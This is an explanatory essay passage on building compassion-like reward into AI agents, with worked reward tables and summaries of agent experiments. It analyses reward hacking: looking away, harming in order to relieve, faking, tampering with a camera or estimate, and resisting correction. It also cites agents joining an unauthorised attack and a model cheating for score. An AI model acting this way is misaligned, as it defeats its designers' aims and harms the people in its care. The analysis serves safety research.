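In his 2026 notes, Byrnes suggests departing from human social drives by setting the agent to treat everyone as a friend, so that Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward never arise. The agent would need concepts for human emotions that its reward circuit could recognise, and it would have to apply them when it noticed a person. It could learn some of this from large amounts of online video, but Approval Reward would also require conversation with people who responded to what it did.

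The five failures would carry over to the agent. It might be as indifferent to humans as humans are to bacteria if its detectors for people were too narrow, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if they were too broad. Byrnes also recommends rewarding the agent for paying attention to people, which would counter the incentive to look away.

An agent that paid full attention to people's suffering could still do harm. Byrnes thinks that a powerful AGI with Sympathy Reward alone would try to maximise pleasure, for example by strapping people to tables and giving them heroin. He wants Approval Reward to restrain it, because people disapprove of being treated that way and the agent would come to take pride in respecting their wishes. How to balance the two is unsolved, since Sympathy Reward overrides everything else if it is too strong and does nothing if it is too weak. Approval Reward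 is also risky, because an agent that wanted admiration might flatter or manipulate people to get it.

Another open question is whether the agent's designers should keep correcting its reactions. If they keep training it with labels for good and bad, it may find situations where the labels no longer match what they meant. If they stop, its understanding of the world will change while its reactions stay as they were. The human model has a related difficulty, because the correction that keeps the girl's other predictions accurate would also erase her response to her brother.

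### What is speculative

Byrnes is most confident about the division between two systems, the detectors for other people and the predictors that extend them. He feels "pretty good" about the roles of involuntary attention and the empathetic simulation. He considers the circuit for compassion and spite, which produces Sympathy Reward, much more speculative and at best oversimplified. He is also unsure how the brain classifies someone as a friend or an enemy.

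The animal research supports the idea that cells in the hypothalamus can produce social behaviour and make it rewarding, but it does not show that those cells read out simulations of another animal's feelings. Nobody has found the flag or the circuit. The essay has also appeared as a preprint, and the abstract of the 2026 version describes the answer as a sketch.

Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments could test the model. In comments on his 2025 essay, he says he could easily explain most results either way, because researchers can't be sure what participants are thinking or how an expression relates to the underlying circuits. The model's fit with everyday experience is therefore weak evidence for it. Byrnes's suggestion for finding the flag would provide a stronger test. Researchers would identify the cells that detect a face, trace where their signals go, and study each destination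 in turn. To support Sympathy Reward, they would then have to show that silencing the circuit removed an animal's reaction to a companion's pain but not its reaction to its own.

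## A worked comparison of reward rules for helping

Byrnes's Sympathy Reward gives an agent a reason to help someone who is suffering and also a reason to stop thinking about them. The example below uses hypothetical numbers to show which reason is stronger under different reward rules.

Someone suffers at level 10 on each of five steps. At step 1 an artificial agent does one of three things:

- It helps, at a cost of 6, and the suffering ends.
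- It looks away, at a cost of 1. The person goes on suffering, but the agent no longer perceives it.
- It stays and does nothing, which costs 0.

The action takes effect at step 2, so the person suffers at step 1 whatever the agent does. One point of suffering counts as much as one point of cost, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total reward over the five steps.

Designers can base the reward on the suffering the agent perceives or on the suffering it estimates, which still counts when the agent stops attending to it. They can also choose whether to punish the agent while the suffering lasts or reward it when the suffering falls.

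| Rule | Help | Look away | Stay | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on perceived suffering | −16 | −11 | −50 | Looks away |
| Penalty on estimated suffering | −16 | −51 | −50 | Helps |
| Reward for reducing perceived suffering | +4 | +9 | 0 | Looks away |
| Reward for reducing estimated suffering | +4 | −1 | 0 | Helps |

### Punishing the agent for suffering

A penalty on perceived suffering is the closest of these rules to empathic distress. If the agent helps, it loses 10 for the suffering at step 1 and 6 for the effort. If it looks away, it loses the same 10 but only 1 for the effort, so it looks away. When it can't look away, it helps, because helping totals −16 and not helping totals −50. Batson predicted the same behavior from people who only want relief for themselves.

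Worse suffering would not change the choice. At level 100, helping would total −106 and looking away −101, because both end the penalty at step 2 and only their costs differ. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a similar example, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing messes might close its eyes. Capping the reward can stop an agent from chasing extreme payoffs, but it would not stop the robot from closing its eyes.

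If the penalty depends on the person's estimated suffering, it continues after the agent looks away. Looking away is then slightly worse than doing nothing, and the agent helps.

This works only if the agent's estimate of the suffering lasts. Suppose the estimate keeps a fraction k of its value for each step out of sight. Looking away then gives a total reward of −(1 + 10 × (1 + k + k² + k³ + k⁴)). If k is 0.5, the total is about −20.4, and the agent still helps. If k is 0.3, the total is about −15.3, and it looks away. The choice switches when k is about a third, even if the suffering goes on indefinitely. An agent that forgets quickly therefore behaves much like one that counts only the suffering it sees.

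### Rewarding the agent for relief

Rewarding reductions in suffering looks more like compassion, because the agent gains when the person's suffering falls. An agent that helps gains 10 points for the relief and loses 6 for the act. But if the reward is based on perceived suffering, turning away also lowers that from 10 to 0, so the agent gains the same 10 points and loses only 1. It prefers looking away by 5 points, as it did under the penalty.

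Whether a reward signal tracks estimated or perceived suffering therefore matters as much as whether it is pleasant. An agent that receives only punishment will help if the punishment increases with its estimate of the other's suffering. An agent that receives a pleasant reward for relief will withdraw if the reward depends on perceived suffering, because it can get the reward by turning its camera away. So engineers who copied only the warmth of compassion could still build an agent that withdraws.

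Rewarding reductions also has its own weakness, because it ignores how long suffering lasts. The rule comes from models of hunger and thirst. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define drive as the distance between the body's state and its ideal state, and reward as a fall in drive. They show that if an agent values future rewards as much as present ones, its total reward depends only on its starting and final states. In the example, an agent that waits until step 4 to help still gets +4, although the person suffers for three more steps. Under the penalty on estimated suffering, waiting would lower the agent's total from −16 to −46.

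Keramati and Gutkin answer that animals discount future rewards, which gives them a reason to hurry. In the example, that reason is weak. If each step of delay takes 10% off a reward, an agent that waits until step 4 loses only about 1.1 points under the reductions rule, compared with about 23 under the penalty. Under the reductions rule, an agent with something else to do might therefore leave the person in pain for a while.

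*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) uses the reductions rule for pairs of agents, adding the partner's drive to the agent's own at half weight. This homeostatic coupling makes the partner's need part of the agent's own internal need. In simulations in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026), seeing a partner's need changed nothing without such coupling.

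The weight on the person's suffering matters more under the reductions rule than under the penalty on estimated suffering. At half weight, the agent in the example would gain only +5 from relief, less than the reward it loses by helping, so it would do nothing. Under the penalty it would still help, because helping totals −11 and staying totals −25. The agent helps only if the weight is above 0.6 under the reductions rule, or above 0.15 under the penalty.

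### Causing harm in order to relieve it

The reductions rule becomes dangerous if it rewards relief without penalizing harm, because an agent can then gain by causing suffering and relieving it. Similarly, the cleaning robot may make messes to clean if it is rewarded for cleaning them up. Suppose that nobody is suffering, and the agent loses 1 by hurting someone, which raises the suffering from 0 to 10. It then loses 6 by relieving the suffering but gains 10 for the reduction. Its total is −1 − 6 + 10 = +3, and it can do this repeatedly. If the agent also loses 10 when the suffering rises, its total is −7.

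An agent that would never hurt anyone could still fail to prevent harm. Suppose giving a painkiller before a dressing change carries a penalty of 2 and prevents all the pain. If the agent is rewarded only for relief, giving the painkiller early scores −2, while waiting until the patient cries out before helping scores +4. Penalizing increases in pain at the same rate corrects this, because waiting then scores −6.

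Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result that explains why equal charges work. If every situation has a score, and the agent receives extra reward equal to the change in score whenever it moves from one situation to another, the extra reward never changes which course of action is best. In the example, the score is the negative of the person's suffering. If the agent causes harm and then relieves it, the score returns to where it began, so the agent gets no net extra reward, and the deductions for both actions still apply.

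Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested what happens without the equal charge. Their agents had to cross a small grid to reach a goal, and earned a bonus for getting closer but lost nothing for moving away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculated that stepping back and forth between two squares could earn about as much as reaching the goal. None of the agents learned the task in 20 runs.

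With equal penalties, no agent can raise its total reward by looping, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps of a loop can still earn a positive reward. In the example, the relief step earns +4 on its own. If the designers penalized the agent only for harm it caused itself, it could let other people cause the harm and then collect the +4.

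An extra reward covered by Ng and colleagues' guarantee never changes the best course of action, so it can't make an indifferent agent helpful. For tasks that end, the guarantee requires the score to return to zero at the end, as if the suffering had stopped. Under that requirement, an agent that stayed and did nothing would receive +10 when the task ended, while one that helped would still get +4. The reductions rule makes the agent help only because it bases the reward on how the person is actually doing at the end.

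### Paying the agent to attend

Designers could also keep the penalty on perceived suffering and add a bonus for each step the agent spends attending to the person. An agent that helps and stays gets the bonus five times, and one that looks away gets it once. Without the bonus, helping scores 5 points less than looking away, so the four extra bonuses make helping score higher if each is worth more than 1.25. With a bonus of 2, helping totals −6, looking away −9 and staying without helping −40.

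If the designers pay the bonus only while the person is suffering, it no longer encourages helping. An agent that helps gets the bonus once, because the suffering ends after step 1. An agent that looks away also gets it once, so raising the bonus can't make helping score higher than looking away. An agent that stays and does nothing gets it five times. If the bonus is 10, staying without helping totals 0, looking away −1 and helping −6, so the agent watches the person suffer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the general problem that a bonus repeated at every step can give an agent a reason to delay finishing a task.

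### Faked distress

An agent that responds to estimated suffering usually bases its estimate on how people look and what they say. In one of Yoshida and Man's experiments, each agent learned how its own internal states showed in its expressions, then used this to infer its partner's need from its partner's expression. This was reliable because both agents produced expressions by the same fixed process, so neither could pretend. It would be less reliable with people, who may pretend to suffer or stoically hide real pain.

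In the example, someone who feels nothing but acts as if she is suffering at level 10 can get the agent to spend 6 on her. The agent would not learn from this, because its reward depends on its own estimate of her suffering. Under the reductions rule, it would earn +4 each time she fooled it.

A more sceptical agent could weigh the chance that the distress is real. Under the penalty on estimated suffering, it would help when that chance was above 15%. Under the reductions rule, it would help only when the chance was above 60%. The penalty makes the agent easier to exploit, while the reductions rule makes it refuse people who have a 50% chance of being in pain.

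Better lie detection would not remove the incentive altogether. *Social drives 1* points out that people have strategic reasons to feel emotions as well as to fake them. If an agent always goes first to whoever is most upset, people may become genuinely more upset.

The agent could also learn to stop people from showing distress. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argues that if a reward depends only on outward behaviour, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught. Similarly, a reward based on displayed distress is the same whether a patient feels better or has learned to keep quiet.

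### Relief the person doesn't want

Every rule in the table scores suffering without counting what the sufferer wants. Suppose a patient refuses sedation because he wants to be awake when his daughter visits. If sedating him takes 2 points off the reward, sedation scores −12 under the penalty on estimated suffering, while the help he would accept scores −16. Sedation also scores higher under the reductions rule, at +8 compared with +4.

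The designers could penalize the agent for overriding a refusal, and a penalty above 4 would be enough here. But if sedation were the only thing that worked, the agent would get −12 for sedating him and −50 for leaving him in pain, so the penalty would have to be above 38. It would have to be higher if his pain were worse or lasted longer, so a fixed penalty protects his wishes only up to a certain amount of suffering.

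Byrnes thinks Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink, or to interrupt a struggle the person finds meaningful, though Approval Reward usually outweighs that motive. People can also misjudge what would help, because they tend to assume others like what they like.

A rule that scores only suffering also scores death as complete relief. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, a scoring convention can produce a similar mistake. Stepping into lava ended the run, and the score went to zero whenever a run ended, whether the agent had reached the goal or died. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about +0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about +0.12. The agent still did better over a whole run by avoiding the lava. But early in training, a reward based on straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled the number of deaths,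 as the researchers had predicted.

### Tampering with the estimate

If looking away no longer increases its reward, an agent may still gain reward by changing its own estimate of the other's suffering. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. Similarly, an agent at a bedside could tape a picture of a contented patient over its camera lens.

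Looking away and taping a picture over the lens need different remedies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes agents that exploit a badly chosen reward from agents that interfere with how the reward is measured. Looking away exploits a badly chosen reward, and designers can fix it by choosing a better one. Taping a picture over the lens interferes with the measurement, so designers would have to build the agent so that it can't control its own reward signal.

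An agent has more incentive to deceive itself as it becomes surer that it can. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes Ring and Orseau's argument about a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations to get the maximum reward of 1. They argue that an agent that expects an average reward of 0.8 without the box will use it once it is more than about 83% sure that the box exists.

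To fix this, Everitt and colleagues, crediting Bill Hibbard, propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observations. The agent knows it has put up the picture, so it still believes the patient is in pain. They show that such an agent has no reason to corrupt the model that produces its beliefs if it judges future outcomes by its present model and assumes it will keep doing so. If it expects to use a different model later, it may have reason to protect the present one, perhaps even against correction.

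Even then, the reward function has to read the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent has to be able to tell from its observations how the patient is doing. The result also assumes the agent affects the world only through its outward actions. In Byrnes's account of the brain, reward also shapes what a person thinks about, so a brain-like agent might learn to believe comforting things without tampering with its camera.

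A weaker form of the same problem is avoiding bad news. Suppose the agent assumes that patients it hasn't visited are fine. Under the reductions rule with equal charges, it loses 10 when it finds one in pain and gets back only 4 by helping, so it does better not to visit. The designers could prevent this by having it assume a realistic average for each unvisited patient, which is 5 if half of them are suffering at level 10. Good and bad news then cancel out on average, and the agent gains by visiting because it can help those in pain.

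An agent's learned values might also keep it from tampering. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes notes that people often avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. An agent that had come to care about its patient might refuse to tamper for the same reason. But continued training would fit its values more closely to the reward, including the reward's errors.

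### One sufferer crowding out others

According to *Social drives 1*, someone too eager to make one person feel better may do it at another's expense, or leave the person they meant to help worse off later. Byrnes considers this the main truth in Bloom's case against empathy.

A bonus for attending can make this worse. Suppose the agent has the penalty on perceived suffering and a bonus of 2 for each step it attends to anyone. By step 2 its first patient is comfortable, and a second patient in the next room is suffering at level 10. If the agent stays with the first patient until step 5, it earns +8. If it goes next door and helps, it gets the same bonuses but loses 10 for seeing the pain and 6 for relieving it, which totals −8, so it stays with the first patient.

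A penalty on estimated suffering would send the agent next door, because the second patient's pain counts wherever the agent is. But counting everyone makes tampering with the estimate more attractive. If the agent believes that 100 people are each suffering at level 10 for five steps, helping one of them improves its total by 34, while erasing the estimated suffering would improve it by up to 4,000. A reward that counts more sufferers therefore needs stronger safeguards against the agent altering its own estimate.

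## What experiments with artificial agents show

Researchers have trained simulated agents with a reward for reducing another's need, one of the rules in the worked comparison. The agents learned to help, but none of them could look away. Language models have also responded to other agents that say they are struggling, though it is harder to tell why.

### Sharing food through a mesh

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) built a small simulation based on capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a neighbour who has none. They extended it in 2025. One agent, the possessor, has food, and the other, the partner, has none and can't act. Each has either high or low energy. On every step, an agent with high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it gets food. The possessor can eat, which restores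 its own energy, or pass the food, which restores the partner's. The run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

The reward follows the reductions rule, so the possessor gains when its drive falls:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

Here β is a constant that sets the scale. An agent's drive is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy, so going from low to high earns 2.94 if β is 1. With homeostatic coupling at half weight, the possessor's drive becomes:

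drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

A coupled possessor therefore earns 1.47 by restoring a partner at low energy. If both are low, it gains more by eating first, and it can pass at the next step. Without coupling, the possessor earns nothing by passing and still faces the 10% risk of dropping.

Yoshida and Man varied whether the possessor could perceive the partner's energy and whether the partner's need counted in the possessor's own drive. They trained 20 possessors in each condition.

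| Condition | Perceives partner's energy | Partner's need counts in own drive | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passed |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passed |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passed often, whatever the partner's energy |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passed mainly when the partner was low |

Both agents lasted long only in the two coupled conditions. The affective possessor could not tell when its partner was hungry, so it gave too much food. Coupling motivated the possessor to help, and perceiving its partner's state let it help when food was needed.

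The same difference appeared in two larger tasks. In a corridor, the possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to a partner trapped at the other. On an open field, both agents could move, but one that ran too low on energy could not move again until its partner fed it.

### Reading need from an expression

In those tasks the simulator gave the possessor its partner's energy as an input, or added it directly to the possessor's drive. Yoshida and Man then had the possessor infer that energy from the partner's expression, a list of five numbers. The possessor had access to its own energy and expression, so it could train a small network, the decoder, to infer energy from expression, and then apply it to its partner's expression.

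In the corridor, possessors that used a trained decoder for both perception and coupling kept the pair alive for 2,812 steps on average, compared with 342 for those that used it only for perception. Coupled possessors with an untrained decoder and random settings kept the pair alive for 1,182 steps, far more than Yoshida and Man expected. They have no firm explanation, but suggest the reason may be that energy in the corridor varies continuously. A possessor may be able to give some help even when its reading of its partner's need is rough or distorted.

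### How strong the coupling has to be

Sanyal studied coupling in a program small enough to inspect, which uses hand-written rules instead of learning. The possessor simulates the results of its possible actions and picks the one predicted to leave it in the best state. The partner's welfare affects this choice only through its energy shortfall, which is multiplied by a coupling strength and added to the possessor's own shortfall.

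In the one-step version, the possessor starts with 0.55 energy, the partner starts with 0.20, and there is one item of food. The possessor eats it if the coupling strength is below about 0.91 and passes it above that. Eating leaves the possessor at 0.79 and the partner at 0.19, while passing leaves them at 0.54 and 0.44. Compared with eating, passing leaves the possessor 0.25 lower and the partner 0.25 higher, which is probably why the partner's need has to count almost as much as the possessor's. In Yoshida and Man's task, half weight was enough because a possessor at high energy gave up very little by passing.

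In Sanyal's corridor, the possessor had 18 steps to fetch food and carry it past a hazard to the partner. When energy use was low, it helped at a coupling strength of 0.25 and at every higher value tested. When energy use was medium or high, it never helped and the partner went hungry, even at a strength of 1, where the partner's need counted fully in the possessor's drive. An agent's failure to help is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the motive.

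Sanyal also interfered with the coupling directly. Switching it off or feeding it the wrong value for the partner's energy ended all helping in both tasks, while a sham change that left the coupling intact made no difference. The helping therefore depended on accurate information about the partner reaching the possessor's own drive.

The finding that perception alone produced no help is weaker evidence than it seems, because in Sanyal's program the partner's state can affect the possessor's choice only through coupling. Without coupling, the possessor could not have helped for the partner's sake. Sanyal acknowledges this and says that observation might support helping in richer systems. A person who perceives suffering without sharing it may still help because of a promise or a job, but these agents had neither.

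### Imagining the other's position

Other researchers have had agents estimate how good another's situation is by evaluating it as if it were their own. An early example is *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019). A simulated robot shares a room with a cat that wanders at random, and either can hurt the other in a collision. The robot earns 1 point for every step it survives. It learns the value of its own position from these points, then estimates what the cat's position would be worth if the two swapped places. It chooses actions using a weighted average of the two values.

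Robots that gave the cat's position more weight harmed it less, but they learned more slowly and survived less well. A selfish robot could benefit from harming the cat because doing so removed the only danger in the room. In a second task, a robot and a human collected batteries, and each extra battery was worth less to whichever of them collected it. They split the batteries most equally when the robot gave its own position and the human's the same weight.

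The method assumes that whatever rewards the robot also rewards the other agent. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward by plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not like being plugged in.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related problem, that an agent trying to help may cause damage along the way. Its task is based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, with no reward or penalty for what happens to people or vats.

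To give the agent a wider sense of what matters, Tong and colleagues had it learn the value of each situation under many randomly generated rewards. An agent that walks into a vat can't get out again, so it learns that being in a vat is bad under most of them. The researchers then added two terms to the reward:

- An empathy term is positive when an action improves the other person's situation, compared with doing nothing.
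- A side-effect penalty applies when an action makes the agent's own situation worse under the random rewards, compared with doing nothing.

When nobody was trapped and a vat stood in the way, agents with only the empathy term smashed nearly every vat to reach the goal sooner, while agents with both the empathy term and the penalty left 99% of the vats intact. When rescue required a detour, agents with both terms made the detour in 99.8% of runs. Agents with no added terms never did, and neither did agents with only the penalty, because they would not break the vat.

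Results can be a poor guide to an agent's motives. In one layout, the trapped person's vat lay on the shortest path to the goal, so an agent with no concern for anyone rescued the person 98.7% of the time.

### No way to look away

None of these experiments included an action that stopped the other's need from affecting the agent.

| Task | Actions | Why the agent can't escape the other's need |
|---|---|---|
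| Yoshida and Man, food sharing | Eat, pass | It has no action for it |
| Yoshida and Man, corridor | Left, right, get, eat, pass | The partner's state reaches it at any distance |
| Yoshida and Man, field | Up, down, left, right, get, eat, pass | The partner's state reaches it at any distance |
| Sanyal, one step | Eat, pass, stay | It has no action for it |
| Sanyal, corridor | Left, right, get, eat, pass, stay | The partner's state reaches it at any distance |
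| Bussmann and colleagues, cat | Up, down, left, right, stay | The program values the cat's position even when the cat is out of view |
| Tong and colleagues, vat | Up, down, left, right, smash, stay | It sees the whole grid |

An agent that held food, and whose drive included its partner's need, could reduce that part of its drive only by passing food. Both distress and compassion would lead it to help, as in Batson's experiments when leaving was difficult. The experiments therefore show that agents help when another's need counts in their own reward, but not whether that reward is more like distress or compassion.

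In most of the tasks, adding an action for turning away would not settle this. The simulator supplies the partner's true energy in those tasks, so the possessor's reward would still depend on the partner's need after it turned away, and turning away would bring no relief. The right version for the test is the one in which the possessor reads the partner's expressions, because there it can stop seeing the need.

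Researchers could give the possessor a "turn away" action that replaces the partner's expression with a contented one until the possessor turns back. They would then train two kinds of possessor, one driven by the expression in view and the other by a running estimate of the partner's condition, which keeps falling while the partner is out of sight. Half of each kind would train without the new action.

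| Partner's need enters the drive through | Can't turn away | Can turn away |
|---|---|---|
| The expression in view | Passes food | Turns away |
| A running estimate | Passes food | Passes food |

Turning away should be attractive to the first kind of agent. A fed partner drops to low energy again after ten steps on average, so an agent that helps has to keep helping, while one that turns away need only do so once. The run should also continue if the partner starves, as it did in Sanyal's corridor. Otherwise, the agent might keep checking on the partner to protect its own future rewards.

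Agents with empathic distress and agents with compassion would look equally kind in the left-hand column. If the compassionate agents also turned away, their estimate of the other's suffering would probably be fading too fast, as in the worked comparison. If the distressed agents kept helping, they might not have discovered that turning away brings relief, and longer training would show whether that was the reason.

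### A language model that answers a struggling agent

Language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, now often work alongside other models. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether five such models show consideration for one another. All three work with Anthropic, which makes one of the five models, Claude Opus 4.8.

In one experiment, researchers told Claude that its session had about 12 minutes left and that finishing its own task would take about that long. A message had arrived from another agent working on a mathematical proof, and Claude could either reply or continue its own work. The researchers wrote five versions of the message, with increasing distress, and recorded 150 decisions for each.

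| Distress in the message | Claude replied |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 150 |
| Mild | 0 of 150 |
| Moderate | 1 of 150 |
| High | 142 of 150 |
| Extreme | 150 of 150 |

The jump between moderate and high is surprising because a separate model gave both messages the same distress score, 2 out of 3. But the agent in the moderate message is "regrouping", which suggests that it has a plan, whereas the agent in the high-distress message has been stuck for hours and doubts it can finish. Claude may have been responding more to whether the agent needed help than to how upset it sounded. Testing Claude with one message from an agent that is calm but stuck and another from an agent that is upset but making progress would separate the two effects.

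Claude could have ignored the message, so this experiment is closer to Batson's easy-escape condition than the simulations are. But ignoring it only let Claude avoid replying, because the message stayed in the text Claude was working from whichever tool it chose. Claude also had only one decision to make, and replying isn't the same as helping with the proof.

Claude was much less responsive in a longer version of the experiment, where it worked through its own tasks while another agent posted about its bad day on a shared channel. Claude comforted or praised the other agent in 15% of runs and offered help in 3%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro offered help in 29%. Claude may have replied almost every time in the short experiment largely because it had only one message to read and two buttons to choose from.

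Some of the other results resemble findings from research on people. When Claude monitored conversations between agents, it was less likely to intervene for a mistreated agent if doing so left more of the other conversations unreviewed. It also favoured agents labelled as Claude. In a task about sharing scarce resources, it gave them to a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Claude Opus 4.8 in 51% of cases, and to a Claude Opus 4.8 agent labelled as GPT-5.5 in 15%. Bloom criticises human empathy for much the same partiality.

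Cassel and colleagues say they can't show what causes this behaviour. Claude might be following human norms about how to answer someone who is upset, have a general aversion to text that sounds distressed, or assume that the other agent shares its goals. It might also suspect a test, though it said so in fewer than 1% of transcripts.

Agents' concern for each other could also do harm. Roughly 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their peers". Cassel and colleagues think it is unclear whether the agents cared about each other's welfare or saw the whole group as themselves.

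### Emotion directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for emotion inside a language model and test whether changing it alters what the model does. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* describes a typical method:

1. Run the model on texts that people have labelled with an emotion, such as fear, and record its internal activity.
2. Compare this with its activity on texts that have other labels, and extract the main pattern in the difference. Researchers call this pattern a direction.
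3. Add a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it works on a new task. This is steering.

In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three raters who didn't know which texts were which all agreed that steering a model between joy and anger had shifted the tone of its writing as intended. Steering toward joy left the writing fluent, but steering toward anger produced mostly garbled swearing. If strong steering also breaks a model's grammar, a change in its decisions may reflect damage more than anger.

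Whether steering a model along emotion directions changes its behavior seems to depend on the strength of the steering. *Social Priors* (2026) compared versions of the model Qwen3-32B that behaved differently in a trust game, where one player decides how much money to send to another who may keep it. The prosocial and antisocial versions differed along all six emotion directions tested. But steering these versions by up to four times that difference changed the amount they sent by at most $0.13 on average, so the emotion directions don't seem to explain why the versions treated other players differently. Stronger steering had larger effects.

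*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) reports larger effects on reasoning, safety and the behaviour of agents over several steps, but stronger steering did not always move behaviour further in the same direction. The right strength is hard to choose because steering that destabilises the model in one task may do almost nothing in another. Cassel and colleagues also cite work by Sofroniew and others in which emotion representations in a Claude model affected how often it cheated to get a high score.

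These experiments don't show that a model feels anything. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) uses "emotion vector" only for a direction associated with labelled text, and notes that a model may encode information about an emotion without using it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a character in a story. The paper argues that evidence of the model's own emotion would have to track what has happened to the model itself, not just what it learned about emotions from human writing.

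In the experiment with the struggling agent, a message full of exhaustion and self-doubt would probably activate Claude's representation of distress simply because Claude has to understand it. Cassel and colleagues did not look inside the models, but researchers could repeat their 750 decisions while steering Claude along a distress direction in some runs and a tenderness direction in others. If more distress made Claude go back to its own work and more tenderness made it reply, the two directions would at least affect behavior in the ways Batson found for the two feelings.
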